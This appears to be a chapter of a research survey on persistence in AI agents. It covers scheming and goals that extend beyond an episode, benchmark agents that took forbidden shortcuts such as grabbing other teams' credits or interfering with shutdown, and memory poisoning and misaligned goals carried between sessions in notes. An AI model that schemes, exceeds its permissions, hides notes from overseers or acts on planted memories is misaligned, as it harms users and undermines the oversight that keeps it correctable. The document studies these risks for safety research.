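*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why this doesn't follow. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers pick, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the results of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the weights. It may be shorter, depending on the details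 of the training process.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a choice that an agent faces once a day. It can defect, taking 1 point for itself, or cooperate, giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. The agent's reward today then depends partly on what happened yesterday:

| | Cooperate today | Defect today |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's agent cooperated | 10 | 11 |
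| Yesterday's agent defected | 0 | 1 |

On any given day, defecting earns one more point than cooperating. Over many days, though, an agent that always cooperates earns 10 points a day, while one that always defects earns 1. Cooperating amounts to giving something up in the present run to leave something useful for a later one.

Krueger and colleagues had already tested simple learning systems on a dilemma of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a system's effect on the situations it will meet later. According to Carlsmith, agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method learned to defect. He thinks this is because the method favours whichever action earns more reward within the day and gives no credit to the earlier choice that made the day a good one, though he calls his understanding hazy.

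A second method, Q-learning, gave mixed results. In one set of five agents, three learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from future episodes. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. Suppose an agent tends to repeat itself, so that nine in ten of its cooperative days follow another cooperative day, and likewise for its selfish days. With Carlsmith's points, cooperating then averages 9 and defecting averages 2, because today's cooperation is credited with points that yesterday's cooperation earned. Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation under a form of population-based training, which runs several agents and favours the more successful ones.

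These agents learned to benefit later episodes without planning for the future. This happened because of how an algorithm assigned credit for rewards, so developers can't tell what a training process encourages just from how they define an episode.

### Where longer goals could come from

Training can give a model a long-term goal even when the incentivized episode is short. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. That goal would earn the same reward as long as the model never had to choose between coins now and coins later. He calls this a beyond-episode goal and describes two ways one could arise.

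In the first case, the goal develops by itself. Goals may not come with time limits unless training adds them, so a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of getting it solved after the time runs out. If the model spends those five minutes writing a letter that urges others to solve the problem within a century, however, it scores badly and training weakens the goal. Developers can deliberately make the model choose between immediate reward and a long-term goal. This works best before the model understands how its training works, because afterwards it might choose the immediate reward to preserve its long-term goal.

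The second route begins with a model that already understands its training and has a short-term goal that earns less than full reward. If the goal became longer-term, the model would have a reason to score well now to gain power later, so training might favour the change. But training adjusts the weights in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the score. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly altering the connections in his brain. He doubts this would work but does not rule it out, since people have wrongly thought evolution could not produce an eye in small steps.

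Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by the standard methods of 2023, would be scheming. A scheming model performs well in training largely to gain power for itself or other AIs later.

Training on longer tasks could make a model more likely to form goals that extend past the end of an episode. A model trained on month-long episodes gets no direct reward for caring about what happens after the month ends, and it loses reward if it neglects the month itself. But Carlsmith suspects that it would get used to reasoning about distant consequences, which might make a longer-term goal easier to form. Developers might also create such a goal deliberately. If they want a model to pursue next year's profit, they cannot wait a year to score each attempt, so they might reward actions that look likely to raise profit. This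 could give the model a goal that extends past the episode, but if the developers judge the actions poorly, it may not be the goal they wanted.

An agent may also get a long-term goal from its instructions. Carlsmith suggests that agents built from language models could pursue long-term aims that users set, without any training on whether they achieve them. For example, the firm could tell the invoice agent to reduce disputes over the year. The agent would then have a reason to preserve its notes and logins from week to week, though the goal would be the firm's.

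### Reward for one episode or for every copy

A model might also learn to pursue reward itself. It has a reason to leave a password for next week's agent if it seeks reward for every copy with the same weights, since that agent is one of those copies, but not if it seeks reward only in the current episode. In 2026, AI safety researchers were debating which of these motives training is more likely to produce.

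Redwood Research argues that training would stop a model from caring about reward in other episodes, because a model that cared would sometimes give up reward in the current one. One objection is that the model could hide its real motive until training ended. Redwood replies that a reward-seeker has no reason to preserve its way of making decisions beyond the current episode. This is a good answer for a model that already cares only about reward in the current episode, but a model that cared about all its copies from the start would have a reason to hide that motive.

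Redwood's argument also depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose developers ask a model, in a separate episode, to confess whether it cheated on an earlier task. If it cares about all its copies, it may deny cheating so that the developers don't close the loophole, and it will lose reward for lying. Similarly, a copy that helps other copies with shared software may finish less of its own work and score lower. When episodes are isolated, caring about other copies may not reduce a model's reward, so training may leave the motive in place.

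There is reason to expect models to start with the wider motive. Much of the text they learn from refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers then train the copies to have a consistent character. A model might therefore think of itself as all of its copies. Moving between the two motives may require only a change in what the model counts as itself, so training could narrow the motive fairly easily, and notes passed between agents could later widen it again.

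Developers' tests could favour a model whose goals extend past the current task. Being released would help it pursue those goals, so it may behave well when it suspects a test. A model whose only goal is a high current score lacks this reason to behave well, because being withdrawn afterwards would not affect that score. But hiding longer-term goals successfully takes skill, and unnecessary reasoning about the future takes effort away from the task.

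An AI could also have aims of this kind other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might want to be deployed regardless of reward, which would give it a direct interest in staying in use. Redwood has also asked whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives, such as the prospect of someone reinforcing today's actions much later. If so, people other than the developer could give an agent a reason to prepare for the future.

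The narrow motive seems more likely where caring about other copies often lowers reward in training. This leaves much uncertainty about systems whose episodes rarely interact. Some of the Hugging Face agents helped others at a risk to their own tasks, but that does not settle which motive they had, because training had also reinforced their habit of leaving messages.

### Seven tasks with a forbidden shortcut

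*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) reported how often ten existing models broke a rule when that would help them finish a task. Each of the seven tasks took place in a text-based computer workspace and had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent resolved support tickets and could hide notes for its own future sessions instead of using the approved handover queue. In another, it could interfere with the scheduled shutdown of its virtual machine. In the others, it could take another team's cloud credits, use an account with higher privileges, disable cost controls, override a maintenance block or draw on a restricted reserve.

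Some earlier tests had threatened models with replacement or put them under heavy pressure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid such pressure. Their prompt gave the goal without mentioning the shortcut, and the agent had to learn about the rules, deadlines and available tools from ordinary files. No single file contained both a temptation and an excuse. A program then checked what the agent had done to the workspace, so the score did not depend on the agent's explanation.

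The team ran every task in eight versions, three times for each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took a forbidden shortcut or showed related behaviour in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5 per cent.

The conditions also made a large difference:

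| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rule made vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Telling agents that success was critical produced no comparable increase. Agents usually tried the official route first and turned to the shortcut when that route failed. In one blocked task, agents were still 500 credits short after making the permitted savings. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

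This looks more like determination to finish the current task than preparation for later ones. Three tasks, involving credits, maintenance and the virtual machine, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four, including the support-ticket task, accounted for 13, so agents left hidden notes or similar workarounds in at most 13 of the 240 support-ticket runs. But the tasks were short and had no long-running memory, so the benchmark could not show whether agents would later use what they had kept. Newer models may also behave differently.

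### What power-seeking theorems leave unshown

Many arguments about AI and power rely on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that survival and resources are useful for many different final goals. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose final goals are unknown, since the agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give it. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which the invoice agent is far from having.

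In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that those agents will pursue it. People often confuse the two. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the law. An argument that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

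Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, who represent an agent's situation as a network of possible states. The agent has more options in a state from which it can reach more of the network. Being switched off is a state that leads only to itself. The theorem shows that, in a precise sense, keeping options open is better than being switched off under most ways of assigning values to the states.

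"Most" here means most ways of shuffling values among the states. An agent that values being switched off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will choose to be switched off, however many shuffles would favour something else. Thorstad argues that the theorem cannot predict an agent's behaviour without evidence about which values training is likely to produce. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents should now prefer to go there. If a clever agent would see that all those states are equivalent, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

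Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown is different from seeking resources at everyone else's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture a link between the two, but their theorem does not prove it.

Thorstad's evidence that language models have better values is weaker. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours for research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but a model can understand a rule and still break it. In a follow-up to the *Instrumental Choices* tests, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged that a transfer of credits was outside the standard procedure and then made the transfer anyway.

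### Accumulation without a goal of accumulating

Thorstad's and Tarsney's objections don't rule out a more ordinary kind of accumulation. Suppose the invoice agent opens an account on a supplier's billing website to download a missing invoice. Closing the account afterwards would take extra steps and wouldn't help with the reconciliation, so the agent leaves it open and records the details in its notes. The next Monday, another run finds the details and uses the account to download the new invoice immediately. If the agent opens accounts this way every week, they accumulate with a retention rate close to 1.

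Reinforcement learning could encourage part of this pattern even in a model with no goals beyond the current episode. Finding and using an old account earns reward within that episode. The model can also keep leaving accounts behind without being rewarded for it, as long as training does not penalise this.

The firm's choice of which agents to keep can also increase the stock. For example, it might run 100 invoice agents with slightly different instructions, of which ten leave accounts open and 90 close them. The ten work faster because they don't have to regain access every week. Every three months the firm replaces the slower half with copies of the faster half, including their instructions and saved accounts. If agents with open accounts always finish in the faster half, their number rises from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 100 within a year. Real differences in speed would be less consistent,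 so the change would take longer. The firm would have selected for retained access while trying only to process invoices quickly, even if no agent wanted access for its own sake.

Carlsmith describes a similar process in training. If developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of *StarCraft* each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for it. He also notes that tendencies that spread into the future will become more common over time, but he considers such broad selection too weak, compared with direct adjustment of the weights, to matter much for the probability of scheming. That comparison is less reassuring when a firm uses a finished model, because the firm may never adjust the weights, and its selection can increase the stock without changing the model's goals.

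The remedy depends on why the agent keeps things. If it leaves accounts open only because closing them isn't part of the job, the firm can add that step to the job. An agent that wanted access for later might still keep a spare account where the firm would not look. One warning sign would be repeatedly giving up time or reward in the current task to preserve something for a later one. Even that would not prove that the agent had a long-term goal, since Krueger's Q-learning agents made the same kind of sacrifice without one.

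## Always-on and long-running agents in use

A firm no longer has to build its own system to get an agent that keeps notes and logins from week to week. By the end of October 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all announced agents that keep working after the user has left and have access to the user's other accounts. The companies call these agents "always-on", although a typical one is idle most of the time.

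### Waking, running and sleeping

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), a guide for developers, describes a cycle like the one on Cloudflare's platform. An event wakes the agent, which runs, saves information about what happened and sleeps until the next event. A session is the transcript of messages and tool calls from this work. The model works in the same loop as any other agent, but the software around it differs.

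Suppose a supplier's email wakes the invoice agent. The agent starts a session, reads its notes on the supplier, finds the missing purchase order and replies. It records that the dispute is closed and stops after two minutes. If it ran for two minutes every hour, it would be active for 48 minutes a day, or about 3 per cent of the time. Between sessions it would use no tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for.

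An always-on agent can consist entirely of episodic ones. In *Autonomous agents that sleep*, the developer veelenga divides the work between a permanent controller and a series of short model calls. The controller receives events, holds the durable state and starts a single agent turn for each event. The turn does its work, returns a status line and exits. The turns themselves retain nothing, but the whole system still passes Ding and colleagues' test for persistence because the controller can use what it recorded on Monday to direct a turn on Tuesday.

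### What the five parts keep

Anthropic lists five parts of the software around an always-on agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Each can hold something that outlasts a run, though memory is the obvious place to look for persistence.

The event inbox is a durable list of things that have happened, usually a database table. Each source adds its events to the list, and a separate program picks them up. If sources called the agent directly, two simultaneous events might start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. With an inbox, if the invoice agent crashes while handling a supplier's message, the message can still be there when it restarts. Background jobs can also add events, so one run could start a job whose result wakes a later run, even if the agent wrote nothing in its notes.

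A timer guarantees that an agent will run again. Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* describes a Claude agent that checks a Gmail account every hour, reads new messages, drafts replies and adds invitations to a calendar. It needs almost no memory beyond the time of its last run. In the retention formula, a timer leaves *r* unchanged but increases the number of tasks an agent completes in a year. The article suggests checking every five minutes for people with impatient bosses. At that rate, the agent would finish 1,000 checks in three and a half days, compared with 19 years for the weekly invoice agent.

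Developers often have to add memory for an agent to keep what it has learned. The Japanese technology site @IT's *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026) reports that each session on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for running agents, starts with a fresh context by default. Everything the agent has built up disappears when the session ends. To keep some of it, a developer can attach a memory store, a collection of text files that later sessions can read. Anthropic launched the platform on 8 April 2026, added memory on 23 April, and added scheduled runs and vaults for environment variables on 9 June, by which point the platform offered most of what an agent needs to persist.

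Permissions determine which actions an agent can take without asking. If the firm gets tired of approving payment reminders during one busy week and lets the invoice agent send them itself, that permission stays in force until somebody changes it, which Zhu and Cai call authority persistence.

Results reach the user through the outbox. A message may wait there after the run that produced it has ended, but its more lasting effects are elsewhere, such as a corrected ledger or a supplier's growing trust. The outbox is also a natural place for a person to intervene. In the Gmail example, Claude can only draft replies, and the user has to send them.

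### Disposable computers and lasting records

Developers have moved much of an agent's stored state away from the computer where it works. Anthropic originally ran the harness, the session record and the sandbox (the isolated environment for the agent's code) in one container. *The Agentic Runtime* (aicentral) reports that a failure of that container destroyed the whole session. Anthropic then separated the three. If a sandbox fails now, the harness treats this as a failed tool call and can start another sandbox. The session record, a log that the system only adds to, survives.

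In November 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Managed Agents that customers can run on their own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) explains that session history and secrets are kept outside the sandbox, which starts only when a tool needs it. For supported services, a proxy outside the sandbox attaches the password or key to each request, so code inside the sandbox has no access to it. In the hosted version, Anthropic also keeps the credentials for custom tools out of the harness. An agent can therefore have standing access to a system without holding the password.

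This makes agents more reliable and their passwords harder to steal, but it also makes teardown less effective at limiting accumulation. Even if the firm destroyed the invoice agent's sandbox every ten minutes, the agent would still have its notes and mailbox access on Monday. The session log would also survive, though it would have no effect unless a later run could read it.

Routines, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, show how little an agent itself has to store for its work to persist across tasks. A routine combines a prompt, a code repository and a trigger, which may be a schedule or a signal from another program. Each time the trigger fires, the platform starts a new container and runs the prompt to completion. Early users ran routines every night to update the outside software their programs relied on. Even if such a routine keeps no notes, changes accepted into the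 repository one night remain there for the next night's agent.

### An agent that never waits

Headlong is open-source agent software that the Laude Institute and MIT released in August 2026. Its agents run without waiting for an outside event. According to Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), the core is an endless loop that prompts a model to "choose the next thought given your past thoughts". A thought can trigger an action or lead to another thought. A message from a person is added to the stream of thoughts as an observation, and the agent may or may not reply.

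Headlong still works in runs, but each run ends by scheduling the next, so the agent continues without needing a message or a schedule set by a user. It has a checklist only if it writes one.

The institute's staff share an agent called Audel. On its first day, it sent a colleague an unrequested audit of eight neglected branches of code, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. It has also reviewed two colleagues' unfinished work without being asked and found a mistake in one colleague's work. All conversations feed a single stream, so Audel often tells one person what another has told it, even though the staff have asked it not to. The staff have not studied what happens when two people give it conflicting instructions.

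These are the developers' own anecdotes. They show an agent finding work that nobody assigned, but not that continuous thinking works better than an hourly timer. An event-driven invoice agent has no occasion to explore the firm's systems between events, whereas an agent like Audel could explore them all day and add whatever it found to its memory. Audel can also inspect and change its own software, since its tools, memory and skills are ordinary files and programs. The institute calls Headlong research software and recommends running it in a sandbox, with a spending limit and no access to sensitive secrets.

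### The products of 2026

OpenClaw is open-source software that users install on a computer they provide. The notes for an October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), list updates to its automations and a new full-backup feature. If a backup contains an agent's memory and credentials, the owner can restore them after the original machine is gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent* describes Anthropic making Claude Code more like OpenClaw by letting chat messages and monitoring alerts reach a running session.

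The large companies' consumer products also supply the computer. OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, shortly after Meta introduced Muse. *Chatbots to always-on AI*, by the journalist Shivam, compares both with Google's Gemini Spark. Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet, which IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* describes as a research preview for US subscribers.

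| Product | Computer | What it keeps | Connections | Work after the user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Google's cloud | Ongoing instructions | Google services such as Gmail and Docs | Continues with the user's device switched off |
| Muse | Its own virtual machine and browser | Details from earlier interactions | Apps the user allows | Continues after the user closes the app |
| Dots | Its own cloud computer and browser | Context from ongoing projects | More than 4,000 available apps | Handles recurring work and follows up on tasks |
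| Claude Duet | Its own cloud computer and browser | Memory and skills from the user's Claude account | More than 6,000 available apps and plugins | Monitors apps and sends a briefing every morning |

An agent can work in the background without being scheduled to wake. Muse could finish an assignment after the user closes the app and then do nothing until the next request. A dot's recurring work and Duet's morning briefing, however, need something to start the agent again.

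These products also make it less clear when a task ends. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as taking on "ongoing responsibility", and in Duet, only the user can mark a task as complete. A responsibility such as "keep on top of my invoices" has no natural end. Unless the developer sets another time for deleting the agent's notes or withdrawing its access, nothing prompts anyone to do so, and the agent can keep accumulating both as it could in a single very long task.

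The companies have added controls that partly offset this. Users can disconnect any app from Duet at any time, after which Duet retains none of that access. Duet asks before it sends messages, signs documents, deletes anything or makes a payment, and it cannot trade securities even with the user's approval. Users can set rules for dots and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*, open a dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. Meta uses a system called Sentinel to monitor Muse. These are the companies' own accounts of their products, and a control such as disconnecting an app limits accumulation only if people use it.

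Other companies can also take away an agent's access. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorised agent and objecting to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns and said Muse cannot see passwords. IBTimes Australia says Yelp and Delta Air Lines have reportedly moved to block agents from several AI companies. An agent can't use a stored login on a website that blocks it, so the access it carries from task to task can shrink suddenly without any action by the agent or its user.

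### How long agents work

The time that agents can work autonomously has grown quickly. ZenML's *Asynchronous Agents and Long-Horizon Task Execution at Scale* (2026), a software vendor's summary of material from Anthropic, reports more than 12 hours, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for models from 2024. The 12-hour figure describes what agents can do in favourable conditions, not what they do on average.

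METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish such a task much faster than the person would. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure mainly shows that the model had reached the limit of the test.

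Neither measure shows how much an agent keeps after a task. One agent might spend 12 hours moving a firm's software to a new system and then lose its context, files and access. Another might check a mailbox for 30 seconds every hour, using the same login and adding to the same notes each time. The second agent works only 12 minutes a day, but it completes 8,760 runs a year and can carry something over from each, while the first keeps nothing from its much longer run. To measure persistence, a researcher could give an agent the same new task twice, once with everything stored from earlier tasks and once without, and compare what it achieves.

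### Why companies want always-on agents, and how many people use them

Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents largely to better and cheaper models. It says newer models more reliably interpret what users want and check with them when appropriate. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 per cent less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40 per cent less on typical workloads. These figures come from the company selling the models, and the larger saving comes from a single benchmark, but they suggest that the price of long tasks is falling fastest.

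An agent that sleeps also costs less to run. When Claude Managed Agents launched, Anthropic charged eight cents per session hour, plus the model's tokens. Before tokens, a session running nonstop for a year would cost about $700, while one running 48 minutes a day would cost about $23. An agent that thinks continuously also uses tokens around the clock, which is why the Laude Institute advises a spending limit. Operators therefore have a financial reason to prefer agents that persist but seldom run, and such agents can still accumulate power.

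Memory also saves users time because they only have to explain a project once, but it makes switching to a competitor harder.

Always-on agents are probably still a small part of how people use AI. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 三易生活, reported OpenAI's figures from the day it announced dots. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 35 million combined, equivalent to about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's total. Many of those 35 million may have used an agent for one task at a time. Dots were initially available only on OpenAI's more expensive plans, and Duet had a waiting list. Muse has had millions of downloads, but downloads don't measure how many people have connected their accounts and left it running.

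Developers also continue to build agents around separate tasks. At the same event where it introduced dots, OpenAI announced Codex Cloud. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, reports that each Codex Cloud task gets its own isolated environment, with the project's code and tools already in it. A task can continue while the user's computer is asleep, so it may run for a long time, but the next task starts in a different environment. Separate environments suit programming because the project's code already preserves the results. An assistant that manages someone's email has no equivalent record of which messages its user cares about, so its developer has more reason to give it a memory.

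## Memory carried from one run to the next

An assistant seems to remember what its user cares about because the harness has saved text from an earlier run and put it into the new context. How much an agent carries forward depends on how the harness selects, stores and finds that text.

### How a memory reaches the next context

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the cycle as two equations. If session t is a run on one task, then

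c(t) = ρ(M(t − 1), x(t))

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), τ(t)).

Before the session, a retrieval procedure ρ searches the existing memory, M(t − 1), for text relevant to the new request, x(t). The harness adds the retrieved text, c(t), to the context. After the session, a writing procedure U combines the existing memory with the record of the session, τ(t), to produce the new memory.

For the invoice agent, that record includes every invoice, email and database query from Monday's work, most of which will be useless next week. In some systems the model selects what to keep and saves it with a memory tool. In others a separate program, usually built on another model, reads the record and extracts what looks important. It might keep a one-line note that a certain supplier rounds its totals.

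*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to that line next. The harness usually labels it with the date and the task, and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Some systems also compare each new fact with the existing entries. One of them, Memory-R1, can add an entry, rewrite or delete an old one, or change nothing. Others condense many entries into a summary or drop those that are old or seem unimportant.

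When the supplier's next invoice arrives, the harness can compare the embedding of the new request with those in memory and pick the closest entries. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives, in which a second model can choose the relevant memories or the harness can put all of them into the context. Retrieving more memories makes it less likely that something important is missed, but too many clutter the context.

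The harness then places the chosen text before the new request, and the model reads it like any other text. That text can be a fact, such as "This supplier rounds its totals", or an instruction, such as "accept this supplier's corrections without checking", and the harness inserts both in the same way.

### Buffers, vector stores, summaries and files

| Design | What it stores | What a later run reads | Can an agent leave instructions in it? |
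|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation buffer | Recent messages, word for word | The latest messages | Yes, until newer messages push them out |
| Vector store | Past exchanges or extracted facts, with embeddings | The entries most similar to the new request | Yes, but mainly for similar tasks |
| Summary | A condensed account of past work | Usually the whole summary | Only if they survive each rewriting |
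| The agent's own files | Whatever the agent writes | Files that the harness loads or the agent opens | Yes, in its own words |

Files give an agent the most control because no other program decides whether to keep its instructions. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent in one session could use such notes to pass on a goal that it could not yet act on. They built 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first, a prompt gave the agent a goal its user would not want, but the agent lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to pursue it. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task could read the notes and could act on the goal. In one scenario, the goal was to soften emails that the user had asked the agent to send exactly as dictated.

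Across ten models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58 per cent of trials when the first agent's prompt stated it, and in 18 per cent when the prompt described only what the first agent valued, leaving that agent to infer the goal. The second agent never carried out the goal when the first had an ordinary prompt. The team used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, so these rates show that memory can carry a goal from one agent to the next, but not how often this would happen unprompted.

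In eight combinations of model and scenario, the team inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions that added notes of their own. The original note remained almost fully effective in five of the eight combinations. The three failures involved the most harmful goals. In one of them, memory also carried forward a warning, added by an intervening session, that the earlier note was malicious.

### Risk as the history grows

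Memory can cause trouble even if nobody writes a harmful note. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent becomes less safe as harmless work accumulates in its memory. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on a patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply.

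Researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Violations mounted both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. Simply counting violations over time would therefore be a misleading measure of memory's effect.

The team therefore kept the test questions the same and varied only the memory. They replayed the start of a history, froze the memory, and asked 40 questions without letting the agent store anything new. Then they reset the agent and repeated the test with a longer history, in steps of 200 interactions. The same model also answered every question with no memory at all, a baseline they call NullMemory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if three conditions held:

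- the answer with memory was unsafe;
- the answer without memory was safe;
- the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

The study compared eight designs: full memory, short-term memory, long-term memory, Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree. Two of the histories were synthetic, with about 4,000 interactions each, and represented a medical practice and a university registrar's office. As these histories grew, memory-induced violation rates reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent for designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed flat for short-term memory, often at 10 to 20 per cent. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 5 to 15 per cent, but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the history lowered MemTree's rate substantially but otherwise left most of the increase in place, so the amount of stored material mattered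 more than its order.

Summaries introduced errors that were not in any of the original emails. In one case, two authorised emails promised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees. The summary turned these into a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

The team also tested agents that write their own memory files, on OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw. Each of 20 programming tasks led the agent to follow a note it had written earlier, and doing so risked exposing a password or key. The researchers left that note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes on other work. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10 per cent on OpenClaw but reached 30 per cent on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem. The results fit two possible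 explanations, that the extra notes weakened the influence of safety instructions or that they made handling credentials seem routine.

The team chose office questions that had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot, so the office rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The AI model that judged the answers was also too strict. A person who checked a sample of its judgments agreed with 81 of the 161 it had labelled as memory-induced violations.

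Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every length of history, but some may raise them more as the history grows. The judge sometimes mistook a person's own data for somebody else's, and a fuller memory has more of that data to return. The tests with passwords and keys are better evidence for the trend because a program searched for the exact text of each credential, so no judge was needed. Together, the results suggest that a developer who tests an agent with an empty memory learns little about how it will behave after six months of work.

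### Planted memories

An outsider can also use an agent's memory through memory poisoning, which means placing false information or an instruction in an email, document or web page so that the agent stores it during ordinary work. Yang and colleagues point out that if an agent without memory believes a false email about where to send invoices, it may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as its user's preference may leak every later invoice too.

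In one experiment, researchers planted one item in the result of a single tool call and followed the agent through later tasks, with no further action by the attacker. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The item changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 14.5 to 45.7 per cent of task sequences, depending on the memory system. When they refined the item's wording for each memory system, the range rose to between 30 and 71 per cent.

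Memory design explains part of this variation. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, stored the original item in 61 per cent of cases, while the other four systems stored it almost every time. Graphiti stored it but retrieved it in a third of later sessions, because its searches return relationships between things and often omit the original text. A-MEM, which searches notes on past sessions, retrieved it in 90 per cent of them.

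A long, harmless history made planted items less effective. After about 50 earlier conversations, the share of sequences in which a planted item had any later effect ranged from zero for Letta to 45 per cent for Memora. This is compatible with the finding that risk grows with history, because the two studies measured different things. A larger memory gives any one planted item more competition, but it is also more likely to contain something wrong for the task at hand.

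Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories mostly have no effect until their subject comes up again. Across six models, attacks aimed at an assistant's answers succeeded from start to finish in 41 to 74 per cent of cases when the later conversation was on a related subject, and in at most 1 per cent when it was on an unrelated one. Attacks aimed at an agent's actions succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related cases and at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones. The invoice agent does the same kind of work every Monday, so a planted memory about that work would be relevant to almost every run.

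*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same item hundreds of times. The attacks in these two studies needed only one exposure. Avoiding the problem has a downside, though, because *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving more freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

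### Can memory change an agent's goals?

In his 2025 essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd argues that memory could change what an AI system pursues, even without an attacker. He compares a model without memory to a person who cannot learn anything new, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn which errors are common. Employers will therefore want agents that learn on the job, and Herd expects some of what they learn to affect how they apply their values. A child who discovers that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AIs are people, store that conclusion, and then apply its values to those AIs too.

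Herd thought it would be hard to block this kind of learning without also blocking useful learning. He left open whether the result would be bad, since an agent that reflects on its values might make them more coherent. He also described his evidence as anecdotal and called for experiments.

Researchers have tested how accumulated memory affects an agent's safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it had accumulated strategies from its own work. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45 per cent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which an agent stores the interactions that earned good feedback and uses them as a guide in similar situations. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers dropped substantially when the researchers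 removed the memory.

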